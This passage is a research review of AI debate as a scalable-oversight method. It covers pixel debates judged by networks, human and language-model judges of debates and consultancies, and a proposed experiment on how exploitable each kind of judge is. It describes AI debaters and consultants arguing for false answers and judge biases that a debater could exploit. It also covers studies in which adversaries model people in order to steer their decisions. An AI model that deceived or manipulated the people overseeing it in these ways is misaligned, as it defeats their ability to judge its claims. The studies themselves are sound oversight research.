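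In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a similar question about a band. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and you want to persuade someone else that the band is bad. You can say that the second musician from the left was terrible, or that the fourth was. About 66% of students preferred to criticize the second. Here too, skipping the nearer musicians sounds like admitting that they were good.

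A nearby example may also just seem more relevant, as it would in ordinary conversation. Or the students may have overestimated their listeners, as Farina and Leccese's senders did when they expected receivers to be more suspicious of gaps than the receivers were.

### From cards to photographs

The card games test how people reason about selection without also testing whether they can recognize what they are shown. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out much of the task of judging fragments. Players can easily read the number on a card, but a judge may mistake a patch of a cat's flank for part of a dog, even after fully allowing for the debater's motive.

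Senders in these games also have very little to choose from. With two cards, the higher one is a 9 only 21% of the time. With ten cards, the highest would be a 9 about 69% of the time, so the receiver would learn much less about the others from seeing it. A debater who uncovers four of a photograph's 256 squares has far more choice. Judges who correct for selection as well as Burdea and colleagues' receivers did might still correct far too little when judging such a photograph.

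Knowing what to correct for is also harder with a photograph than with cards. Card players know exactly which numbers are possible and how likely each one is, but someone judging a photograph can only guess what the covered squares might show.

Photographs give the judge some advantages, though. Neighboring squares belong to the same scene, so a judge can check whether they fit together, whereas one card gives no information about the next. The judge can also see that squares are covered, and this might be a reminder that something is missing. But Farina and Leccese's receivers saw "No message" in place of every hidden number and still guessed too high.

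## Debates over a few pixels, with a neural network as judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on AI debate. Two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a neural network that couldn't see the rest of the image.

### Six pixels of a digit

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name a digit from six pixels, chosen at random from those that weren't black, and another to do so from four. They then froze both judges, so that neither learned from the debates, because further training would have required the correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

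Both players saw the whole digit. One had to argue for the true answer and the other had to lie, and they took turns uncovering one non-black pixel at a time. In one example, the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar uncovers pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. The honest player replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

The players were search programs. Before each move, a program tried out 10,000 ways the game could continue, mostly promising ones, and checked how the judge would react at the end of each. The results therefore show roughly what very strong players can do with unlimited access to the judge.

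In the main version, the liar had to announce a false digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. In another version, which was harder for the honest player, the liar announced nothing and won if the judge named any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Who goes first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no fixed lie | Honest wins, fixed lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
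| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar did about 15 percentage points worse with six pixels, and 26 points worse with four, when it had to commit to a false claim in advance. Without that commitment, the liar can start by making the digit look like a 3 and switch to an 8 if the honest player's pixels fit an 8 better.

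### Comparing 59.4% with 88.9%

The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% in debates with a fixed lie. The difference does not measure the effect of debate alone, because the judge had ten digits to choose from in the first case and only two in the second. Suppose the picture shows a 5, and after six pixels the judge gives a probability of 40% to 3, 35% to 5 and 25% to 8. If it has to choose among all ten digits, it will wrongly choose 3. But if the liar has claimed that the digit is an 8, the judge compares only 5 and 8, and the honest player wins.

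The liar also had an advantage, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and the liar won the picture if any lie succeeded. If the judge had seen the same six pixels in all nine games, beating every lie would have been exactly as hard as naming the right digit out of ten. The honest player did better because it could uncover different pixels against each lie, such as those in the top right when the liar claimed a 6.

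A fairer baseline would come from playing the same nine games with random pixels, but Irving and colleagues don't report one. It could be higher or lower than 59.4%, since the judge would see nine different sets of pixels and would have to get all nine comparisons right.

The version without a fixed lie is easier to compare with the judge's accuracy without debate, because the judge chose from ten digits in both. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four, even though a liar picked half the pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

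None of these figures measures exploitability. Measuring it would require a game in which the liar picks all the pixels, and the 2018 experiment didn't include one.

### Why it helps to go second

The honest player won more often when the liar went first. The difference was 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six when the liar had no fixed lie, but only about 3 when it did.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) explains this with a mathematical model of the pixel game. The player who goes second also moves last, and can choose that move after seeing everything the opponent has shown. In the invented example below, each player uncovers one pixel. The numbers are the probability the judge gives to the true digit.

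| | Liar shows pixel C | Liar shows pixel D |
|---|---|---|
| Honest player shows pixel A | 80% | 30% |
| Honest player shows pixel B | 30% | 80% |

If the honest player goes first, the liar can always reply in a way that leaves the judge at 30%. If the liar goes first, the honest player can always bring the judge to 80%.

The order matters here because the effect of each pixel depends on which other pixel is showing. Kovařík and Carey prove that the order makes no difference when each piece of evidence counts separately and the judge adds them up, because each player then shows their strongest pieces whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order as a check on any debate. If the swap changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. In the 2018 game, the swap changes the result much less with a fixed lie than without one.

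Going second may help partly because the search is limited and the player who goes first has to look further ahead. In a later replication, going second helped a great deal when the search was weak but made little difference when it was strong. However, the replication tested its strongest players on only 100 pictures.

With people as judges, going first could be the better position, because an early glimpse can shape how they see later fragments.

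### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits. In the debates, most of the lies that fooled it were 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of letting players uncover only pixels that aren't black. Most of the pixels in a 5's strokes would also fit an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is the gap on the lower left of the 5, but the gap is black, so the honest player can't show it.

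Squares of a photograph don't have this problem, because a debater can uncover an empty patch as easily as a full one. But something similar can happen when one side needs more evidence than the other. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a claim that is true only if several features are all present, so the honest debater has to show every feature while the liar only has to avoid showing them.

In their model, each debater can reveal a fixed number of features. The judge knows how common each feature is but, like a frozen judge, ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the honest debater can show all of them and win. If it depends on even one more, the debate can end with a completely wrong answer.

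A liar can also waste the honest debater's turns by showing something that looks damaging until the other side explains it. In the photograph of the cat, the dog party might uncover the red collar, and the cat party might then have to use a square to show the small bell hanging from it. If each party gets two squares, that reply uses half of the cat party's evidence.

### Cat or dog, with one pixel each

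Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of the game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two debaters see the photograph, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture to show where things are. Each may uncover only one pixel during the debate.

In their example, the honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who is arguing that the image shows a dog, says the rectangle contains a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They argue over smaller and smaller details until they disagree about the color of one pixel, which the honest debater then uncovers.

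One pixel is very useful here because the debaters rarely have to use it. As in the theoretical debates with claims and challenges, a debater who doesn't challenge a claim about a pixel is admitting that it is true, so the judge can learn the color of many pixels without seeing any of them.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew what they were doing. The honest debater usually won. The researchers even limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar time to invent consistent details.

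Some of the honest debaters' success may have come from the difficulty of lying quickly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes how a judge can ruin the game by asking both debaters to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The liar is at a disadvantage because inventing details takes longer than describing real ones. A language model might be able to do both equally fast, so a result that depends on this disadvantage might not apply to AI debaters. For this reason, the paper cautions against running a full experiment without a more careful design.

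Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment with human judges to future work, and none seems to have followed. The later pixel debates described here also used networks as judges. The claim that people are hard to fool in this game is therefore based on informal play among colleagues.

### A new version with a consultant

In August 2026, an improved version of the digit experiment appeared online. It added a consultant who chooses all the evidence, a comparison the 2018 version lacked.

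The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways. They used three collections of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs) and an altered copy of each. In the altered copies, all the classes had the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels, so that a simple method couldn't tell the classes apart. For each of the six sets, they trained a small network on random masks and then froze it.

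The consultant tried every mask with every possible answer and chose the combination that made the judge most confident. It had no instruction to lie or to tell the truth. In the debates, a proposer named an answer, then the proposer and a critic took turns uncovering cells. The critic tried only to lower the judge's confidence in that answer and didn't defend one of its own. The program found the best moves for both sides by checking every possible game.

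| Pictures | Judge, one random mask | Judge, average of all masks | Consultant's answer | Proposer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

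The last two columns show how often the consultant or the proposer named the right answer. For an earlier run with digits only, *my personal research agenda version 1* reports about the same result, roughly 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy. It argues that the proposer's answer matters more than the judge's verdict, because debate is meant to train a system that people will later use without holding a debate each time.

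### Turning up the strength of the selection

The researchers also varied how hard the consultant and the debaters searched. The strongest consultant always used the most convincing mask. A weaker one picked at random from, say, the thousand most convincing, and the weakest picked at random from all 58,905. (A program that picks at random from its best options is called a *quantilizer*.) Each consultant named the answer to which the judge gave the highest probability on average across the masks that consultant might pick. For the weakest consultant, the average covered all the masks.

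As the consultant became stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six sets. From weakest to strongest, its accuracy fell by between 3.1 points, for ordinary digits, and 22.8 points, for altered digits. The proposer's accuracy changed much less. At full strength, it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the accuracy of averaging all masks.

An invented example shows how a better search can produce worse answers. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the judge's average probabilities over all masks are 70% for 4 and 20% for 9. The weakest consultant picks 4. But with one of the 58,905 masks, the judge gives 9 a probability of 99.9%, while the best mask for 4 reaches only 99.5%. The strongest consultant finds both masks and picks 9.

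The researchers conclude that the critic's main effect is to keep the proposer away from such rare masks. A proposer who controls only two of the four cells can't assemble the exact combination that fools the judge. If this is right, debate helped here mainly by limiting the search, and much less by exposing false claims. Averaging over random masks does almost as well without any critic. Even when the researchers picked the best strength for each set, debate beat the average by less than one point on four of the six sets, and by at most 2.9 points on the other two.

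Averaging isn't a real alternative for a judge who may see only four cells, though, because the masks together cover the whole picture. It also works only when random fragments are informative, and the researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it. When averaging works, it needs few masks. In a separate test with photographs, averaging 144 random masks gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for averaging all of them. A panel of 144 people who each saw a different random mask might benefit in the same way, but nobody has tried it.

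Unlike the consultant's, the judge's own accuracy rose and then fell on five of the six sets. It rose at first because a stronger consultant found clearer evidence, then fell as the consultant began to find misleading masks. On altered digits, for instance, it peaked at 79.5% and ended at 72.0%. On ordinary digits, it kept rising to the end. Moderate selection therefore helped these judges, and only very strong selection hurt them.

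The drops of 3.1 to 22.8 points compare a strong consultant with a weak one, and both were free to give the right answer, so the drops don't measure how exploitable the judge is. Even the strongest consultant made the judge more accurate than a single random mask did on five of the six sets. On the sixth, altered clothing, accuracy fell by 5 points. A consultant who had to defend a wrong answer would probably lower accuracy far more, since the strongest one convinced the judge of a wrong answer on almost half of the altered clothing pictures without trying to.

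### Judges that learn from chosen cells

The researchers then trained new judges on the games. At each step, the program found the best cells to show the current judge, and the judge learned from those cells and the correct answer. Since the judge kept changing, the program had to repeat its search each time, and the search covered only 1,296 possibilities per picture.

Here is how accurate the judges were when they could see which answer the consultant or proposer had named:

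| | Digits | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells each at once | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Debate, one cell at a time | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

(The ranges cover three scoring rules, which differ in whether and when the critic has to name an answer too.)

Debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. In a smaller test with photographs, it was ahead of consultancy by 46.0% to 44.9%, which could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't explain why debates with one cell at a time did worse.

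These judges mostly learned to accept whatever answer the consultant or proposer named. But they were marked wrong during training when they believed a lie, so they also learned to give lower scores to claims that didn't fit the visible cells, and many lies didn't help whoever told them. As with Merlin and Arthur, this trust is safe only as long as the evidence is selected in the same way as during training.

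Training also seems to have reversed the effect of a stronger search. With a frozen judge, stronger consultants gave worse answers. But on altered clothing, a judge trained with a consultant that searched 324 masks reached 73.5%, and one trained with a consultant that searched 1,296 reached 76.6%. Comparing frozen and trained judges isn't quite fair, because the frozen ones faced a search of all 58,905 masks. But a weaker search can't explain the whole improvement, because on altered clothing the consultant facing a trained judge named the right answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for even the weakest consultant facing the frozen judge.

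Judges who couldn't see the proposer's answer did better when they knew who had uncovered which cells. In debates over digits with a critic who named no answer, judges with this information were right 92.3% of the time when each side showed two cells at once, and 85.2% when they alternated. When the researchers mixed up the cells so that the judges couldn't tell whose they were, accuracy fell to 87.0% and 73.7% respectively. The information made little difference when the judges could see the proposer's answer.

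One scoring rule failed badly when the judge couldn't see the answers. The rule let the critic name the same digit as the proposer, and when both named the right one, neither had any reason to show useful cells. The proposer's answers were still about 89% to 94% accurate, but the judge was right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with random masks.

### What small networks can't settle

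The judges in both experiments were very small networks looking at tiny pictures, and the players did not argue about what the cells showed. The 2026 researchers tried a minimal substitute for arguments by letting the players attach one yes-or-no signal to each cell, but this made almost no difference. The players seem to have used the signals mostly to repeat the answer the judge already had.

A more capable judge, or one who hears real arguments, might benefit more from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that written debates about code, logic and mathematics did beat consultancy, but only when the judge model was capable enough. The small networks may have been below that threshold. The pictures may also be the wrong kind of task, since arguments help a judge less when it sees too little than when it has trouble reasoning.

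### Is an untrained person a frozen judge?

People learn to recognize objects partly hidden by fences, branches and other obstacles that nobody arranged to mislead them. Someone judging a sparse-evidence debate for the first time therefore resembles the frozen judge, because their experience is closer to random masks than to masks an opponent picked. Many people in the laboratory games also treated selected numbers as a fair sample, just as a frozen judge treats selected pixels.

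But you can tell a person that both parties want to win, which was not possible with the frozen networks. In the card games, receivers who knew what the sender wanted usually corrected for only part of the selection. A person would therefore probably fall between a frozen judge and a protocol-trained one, at least in how much they trust the evidence.

People are unlikely to close the rest of the gap quickly through practice. The trained judges went through their pictures ten times, or about 600,000 games for the digits. A human participant might play a few hundred, and people in the laboratory games often learned little from feedback.

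People also have the advantage that an adversary can't try every mask on them before choosing one. The consultant could test all 58,905 masks on the network, but a person would remember the picture after the first few. An adversary could use a model as a stand-in for the person, but the rare masks that fooled these networks may well not fool people.

In practice, a person might therefore face a selector who is weak by the standards of the 2026 experiment. Weak selection made the judge more accurate for most of the frozen networks, but the consultant in that experiment could choose the true answer whenever it was easier to support. A human judge whose consultant has to defend a false answer wouldn't get that help, so this result alone isn't a reason to expect the same for people.

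## People and language models as judges of written debates

A person and a language model can judge the same transcript of a debate about a written story. Both see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the story. Experiments with these debates come closer than any others to comparing people and models as judges of chosen fragments. They don't test selection alone, though, because the debaters also argue about what the quotations mean.

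*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the good results for debate come from experiments that hide material from the judge. It argues that hiding material is a poor substitute for a gap in ability, since a well-informed judge can still believe a lie that is too sophisticated to follow. The objection is reasonable if these experiments are used to predict how people would supervise far more capable systems. But they are the right experiments for studying sparse-evidence debates, where the judge's difficulty comes entirely from hidden material.

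### Human debaters, human judges

Short debates of this kind, first tested in 2022, didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to take turns debating and judging. The debates were about obscure stories, so judges began with almost no idea which of the two answers was right.

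Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They saw more of the story in consultancies, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates, so the extra evidence didn't make up for having one party choose all of it.

When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. Their 60% accuracy was better than guessing, even though an adversary had picked every quotation. In the invented game with six cells, judges in the same situation were right at most 35% of the time. The judges of human consultants could ask questions, unlike those in the game, and careful questioning sometimes brought out the decisive passage. But in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

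GPT-4 in 2023 was much worse at misleading people. Judges were correct 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a badly executed lie but still have some doubt about an honest consultant. How easily people seem to be misled therefore depends heavily on who is trying to mislead them.

### The same transcripts for people and models

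*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and questions, but GPT-4-Turbo did all the arguing. On each turn it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the most convincing. The researchers limited transcripts to 900 words in both debate and consultancy. They selected the 21 human judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well.

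| What the judge saw | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People were more accurate than models in every row. But debate added 28 points for both people and models, so people's lead in debates was no larger than their lead with no transcript. This comparison is rough, because people answered a different set of questions when they had no transcript. The gains differed more in consultancy, which added 18 points for people and only 6 for models.

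Part of that contrast may come from how GPT-4-Turbo chose its arguments. It kept the ones most likely to convince a GPT-4-Turbo judge, the strongest of the model judges, so the selection targeted the models' weaknesses rather than people's.

Some evidence suggests that people and models have different weak points as judges. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. When models judged, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 139 points higher than a version of GPT-3.5, a gap at which the higher-rated debater should win about 69% of the time. When people judged, the two debaters performed very similarly. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models are persuaded by different things.

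At least with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose as stronger search made the debaters more persuasive, but fell as it made the consultants more persuasive. The frozen networks that judged pixels also became less accurate with stronger consultants.

In 74% of people's mistakes in consultancies, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. Receivers in the card games had the same trouble interpreting silence. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations.

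### Two very different judges can both score 50%

Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with them scores 50%, as does a judge who ignores them and flips a coin. The models' score of 54% could therefore come from agreeing with the consultant almost every time or from mostly ignoring the consultant and guessing.

The average does reveal how well a judge can tell good consultants from bad ones:

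share of right consultants believed − share of wrong consultants believed = 2 × accuracy − 100%

People believed right consultants 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while models believed them only 8 points more often. People can't have believed more than 44% of the wrong consultants, because a 56-point gap would then put their belief in the right ones above 100%. For models, the 8-point gap isn't enough to work out how many wrong consultants they believed. If they believed 80% of the right ones, for instance, they believed 72% of the wrong ones.

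The problem is worse when consultants choose which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as stand-ins for human judges on nine sets of questions. When the judge couldn't see the source article, a consultant free to choose picked the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been 88% accurate while accepting every wrong answer the consultant defended.

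Kenton and colleagues report that consultants arguing unopposed convinced language-model judges about equally often whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. The weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than with no help.

### Quotations mislead less than arguments

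Khan and colleagues also showed the quotations and the arguments separately to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw only the arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate when it saw both, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations.

For this judge, hostile wording did more damage than hostile selection. That fits the earlier finding that single sentences support right answers more easily than wrong ones. The researchers didn't repeat the test with people, although 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

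Model judges also had several biases that have nothing to do with evidence:

- They preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse.
- Their answer sometimes changed when the two sides swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident both before and after such a change.
- They were overconfident in general, whereas people judging debates were underconfident.
- They sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. With the first instructions that Khan and colleagues tried, the judge trusted these as much as verified ones.

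Elasky and colleagues add that model judges can favor text they wrote themselves. A debater could exploit any of these biases without choosing its evidence well, so a model can look vulnerable to selective evidence when its real weakness is one of these biases. Researchers can remove some of them by limiting the length of arguments and swapping their order.

Human judges also have weaknesses. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, they had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

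### Who believed a wrong consultant about Covid

Unlike an obscure science fiction story, Covid is a subject people already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment with 68 Americans. Half held mainstream views on Covid, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters and judged the claim again.

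Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published results also make it possible to separate right consultants from wrong ones:

| People's views | Accuracy before and after a right consultant | Accuracy before and after a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 86% | 64% → 29% |
| Skeptical | 61% → 82% | 58% → 47% |
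| Everyone | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% |

Consultants who were wrong lowered the scores of people with mainstream views by 35 points and those of skeptics by only 11. Consultants who were right helped both groups by about the same amount, so the skeptics weren't simply more stubborn. The difference is hard to interpret because each group had only 34 people, each judging several claims, and a few gullible or unusually careful people could account for much of it.

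The researchers gave these consultants a collection of web sources that included misinformation, so a consultant with the wrong answer could cite a false page to support it, which is not allowed in a sparse-evidence debate. That may be one reason people ended up well below 50% here but stayed at 60% against human consultants who could quote only from the story.

Practice and selection could also have contributed to the apparent benefit of debate. The 51 people who judged debates had already taken part in consultancies, and the researchers had picked them for their thoughtful answers. However, these judges' accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher than before the consultancies.

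The same experiment shows that judges who are equally accurate in debates can differ in consultancies, where there is no opponent. In debates, people scored 70.1% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 70.7%. In consultancies, people scored 10 points lower than they did in debates, while Qwen scored 19 points lower.

In debates, GPT-4o was also about as accurate as people, at 69.8%, but it often made different mistakes. It gave the same answer as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so GPT-4o and people shared some mistakes but far from all. In consultancies, they agreed only 52.2% of the time, so a consultant who convinced one often failed to convince the other.

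The researchers tested climate claims with model judges only. On both subjects, consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen, and debate misled them less. GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while both kinds swayed Qwen about equally.

### Newer models

All the model judges described so far date from 2024 or earlier. Carro and colleagues used much newer judges and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue the debates, which were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They included no hidden text or verified quotations, so judges had to rely on the arguments and what they already knew.

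| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these models were far more accurate than people, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate made people more accurate but made some of the models less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of those models, though it was still 21 points more accurate than people after the debate. The accuracy of Gemma, a very small model, fell by 25 points, even though an honest debater argued against the false answer throughout.

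People's improvement also needs some caution, because those who judged debates happened to start lower, at 41.3%. Those who judged consultancies started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%. The two groups' changes differed by 19 points, but they finished only about 9 points apart.

If half the consultants were right, a consultancy score of 48.8% means that people believed the wrong ones at least as often as the right ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people believed the right consultants 56 percentage points more often than the wrong ones. The change could be because Claude Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo, or because it didn't have to support its case with checked quotations.

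### Several judges, or a judge with AI help

Combining several people's answers worked well. Carro and colleagues found that groups voting after a debate, with confident members' votes counting more, reached 65.3% accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, similar voting raised people's accuracy in debates from 88% to 95–98%.

Repeated votes from a single model helped less. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times, taking the majority answer raised its accuracy by 4 points, but doing the same for consultancies slightly lowered it. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next, but not those the consultant causes in every judgment. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such mistakes.

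Carro and colleagues also let people discuss the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after the discussion, which could easily be chance. Discussion among people didn't help either (63.0% before and 62.2% after). The AI help was limited, because the two models mostly continued the debate that the person had just read. A model that searched for missing evidence might be more useful.

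### Why these results don't give exploitability

Exploitability compares a hostile selection with a random one, and none of these experiments showed judges random quotations. Here is what they provide instead:

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with no evidence | Accuracy with a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | People | About 50% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | At least 56% |
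| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% | At least 8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% | Not separated from right consultants |

(The two minimums follow from the average scores, on the assumption that judges believed every right consultant.)

The exploitability score could change greatly depending on a missing number, the accuracy Michael and colleagues' judges would have reached with random quotations of the same length. If that accuracy were 70%, exploitability would be 10 points, even though judges did better with a dishonest consultant than with no evidence at all. If it were only 52%, exploitability would be minus 8 points. A negative score is possible because random lines from a long story rarely help, while even a dishonest consultant has to quote something relevant.

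For the Covid claims, the 24-point fall in accuracy measures harm, but it combines the effects of selection, wording and false sources. The fall is also measured from people's accuracy before they saw any evidence. Random true evidence might have raised that accuracy above 61%, and the fall measured from there would be larger.

The evidence comparing people with models is weaker still. On average, people in Khan and colleagues' study were much better than models at telling right consultants from wrong ones, which is the best evidence here that people are harder to exploit. But the models were from 2023, and one of them had selected the arguments according to its own preferences.

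### Judges who believe the caption

In debates about photographs, a model may also rely more on a description of the picture than on the picture itself. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a picture and asked them to choose the better of two answers to a question about it. One answer was correct, and the other followed the same reasoning but got a visible detail wrong, such as a color, a number of objects or a position.

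Park and colleagues also directly asked each model about the disputed detail. This separated cases where the model had misread the picture from cases where it had read it correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer.

| Model | Misread the picture | Read it correctly but judged wrongly | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
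| The second model after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In more than half of the errors, the model could identify the right answer when asked. The models were much better at rejecting a wrong answer when its reasoning was also faulty, so they seem to have been checking the text more than the picture. Training on examples with altered details reduced both kinds of error but didn't eliminate either.

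These were small models, and larger ones may do better. But Kenton and colleagues found a related problem with a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On questions that included images, it was significantly less accurate after talking to a consultant than when it answered alone, even though it could see the whole image throughout.

If a debater uncovers a square of brown fur and writes "the dog's flank", a model might therefore answer "dog" even if it would have said "cat" from the fur alone. Park and colleagues didn't test people this way, so it isn't clear whether the caption would mislead people any less.

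## How to test whether people or models are easier to exploit

Nobody seems to have measured how easy people and models are to exploit on the same pictures. The experiment proposed here would do this, but nobody has run it. Its numbers are design choices or invented examples unless they come from a named study.

### Photographs, judges and selectors

The experiment uses 960 photographs of familiar animals and objects. A program divides each into a 6 by 6 grid, and the judge sees four of the 36 cells, or 11% of the picture. There are 58,905 ways to choose the four cells, few enough to try them all on a small network. If a pilot shows that people can only guess when they see four random cells, every judge should see six instead.

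Before anyone chooses cells, a random draw picks one wrong answer for each photograph, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. The judge chooses between that and the true answer, so guessing is right half the time. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut ten sets of questions about images down to two options for the same reason in *HumanVQA*. When they restored the original two to five options for some of the questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and models' by 18 to 26.

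There are three judges:

- people, who never see the same photograph twice
- a small network, trained on random masks of other photographs and then frozen
- a vision-language model with downloadable weights, so that researchers can query it cheaply and nobody updates it halfway through

Each of them judges the photographs under four kinds of selection:

| Who chooses the four cells | Answer they support |
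|---|---|
| Chance | Neither |
| A helper | The true one |
| A lone adversary | The wrong one |
| Two debaters, taking turns with two cells each | One each |

The selectors can't add captions or arguments. In the main version, the judge sees all four cells at once, in their correct positions on a grey grid, and has no time limit.

The random-cell and lone-adversary conditions are enough to measure exploitability. The helper condition shows whether four cells can reveal the truth at all, and the debate condition shows how much of the adversary's damage an honest opponent can prevent.

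### A person can't answer millions of queries

Trying every mask on every photograph takes about 57 million queries. A small network can process them all, but a person can judge each photograph only once, because they may remember it afterward. For this reason, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, showed each participant only one masked version of an image. Searching for misleading masks only against the network would probably make it look more exploitable than people, even if it isn't.

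Researchers could instead train a model to predict people's answers and have the adversary search for attacks that work on that model. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with a game in which people chose between two squares 100 times and sometimes earned a reward. The adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each square, but it could time them to steer people toward a target square. They trained it against a network that had learned to imitate 484 earlier players. This network chose the target square 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people chose it 70% of the time.

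Even a mediocre predictor of people's decisions can be useful to an adversary. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained predictors on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. The predictors were right only 65% to 79% of the time, but Li and Yin used them to alter the explanations shown with an AI system's advice. The altered explanations made new participants' decisions significantly more unfair to certain groups.

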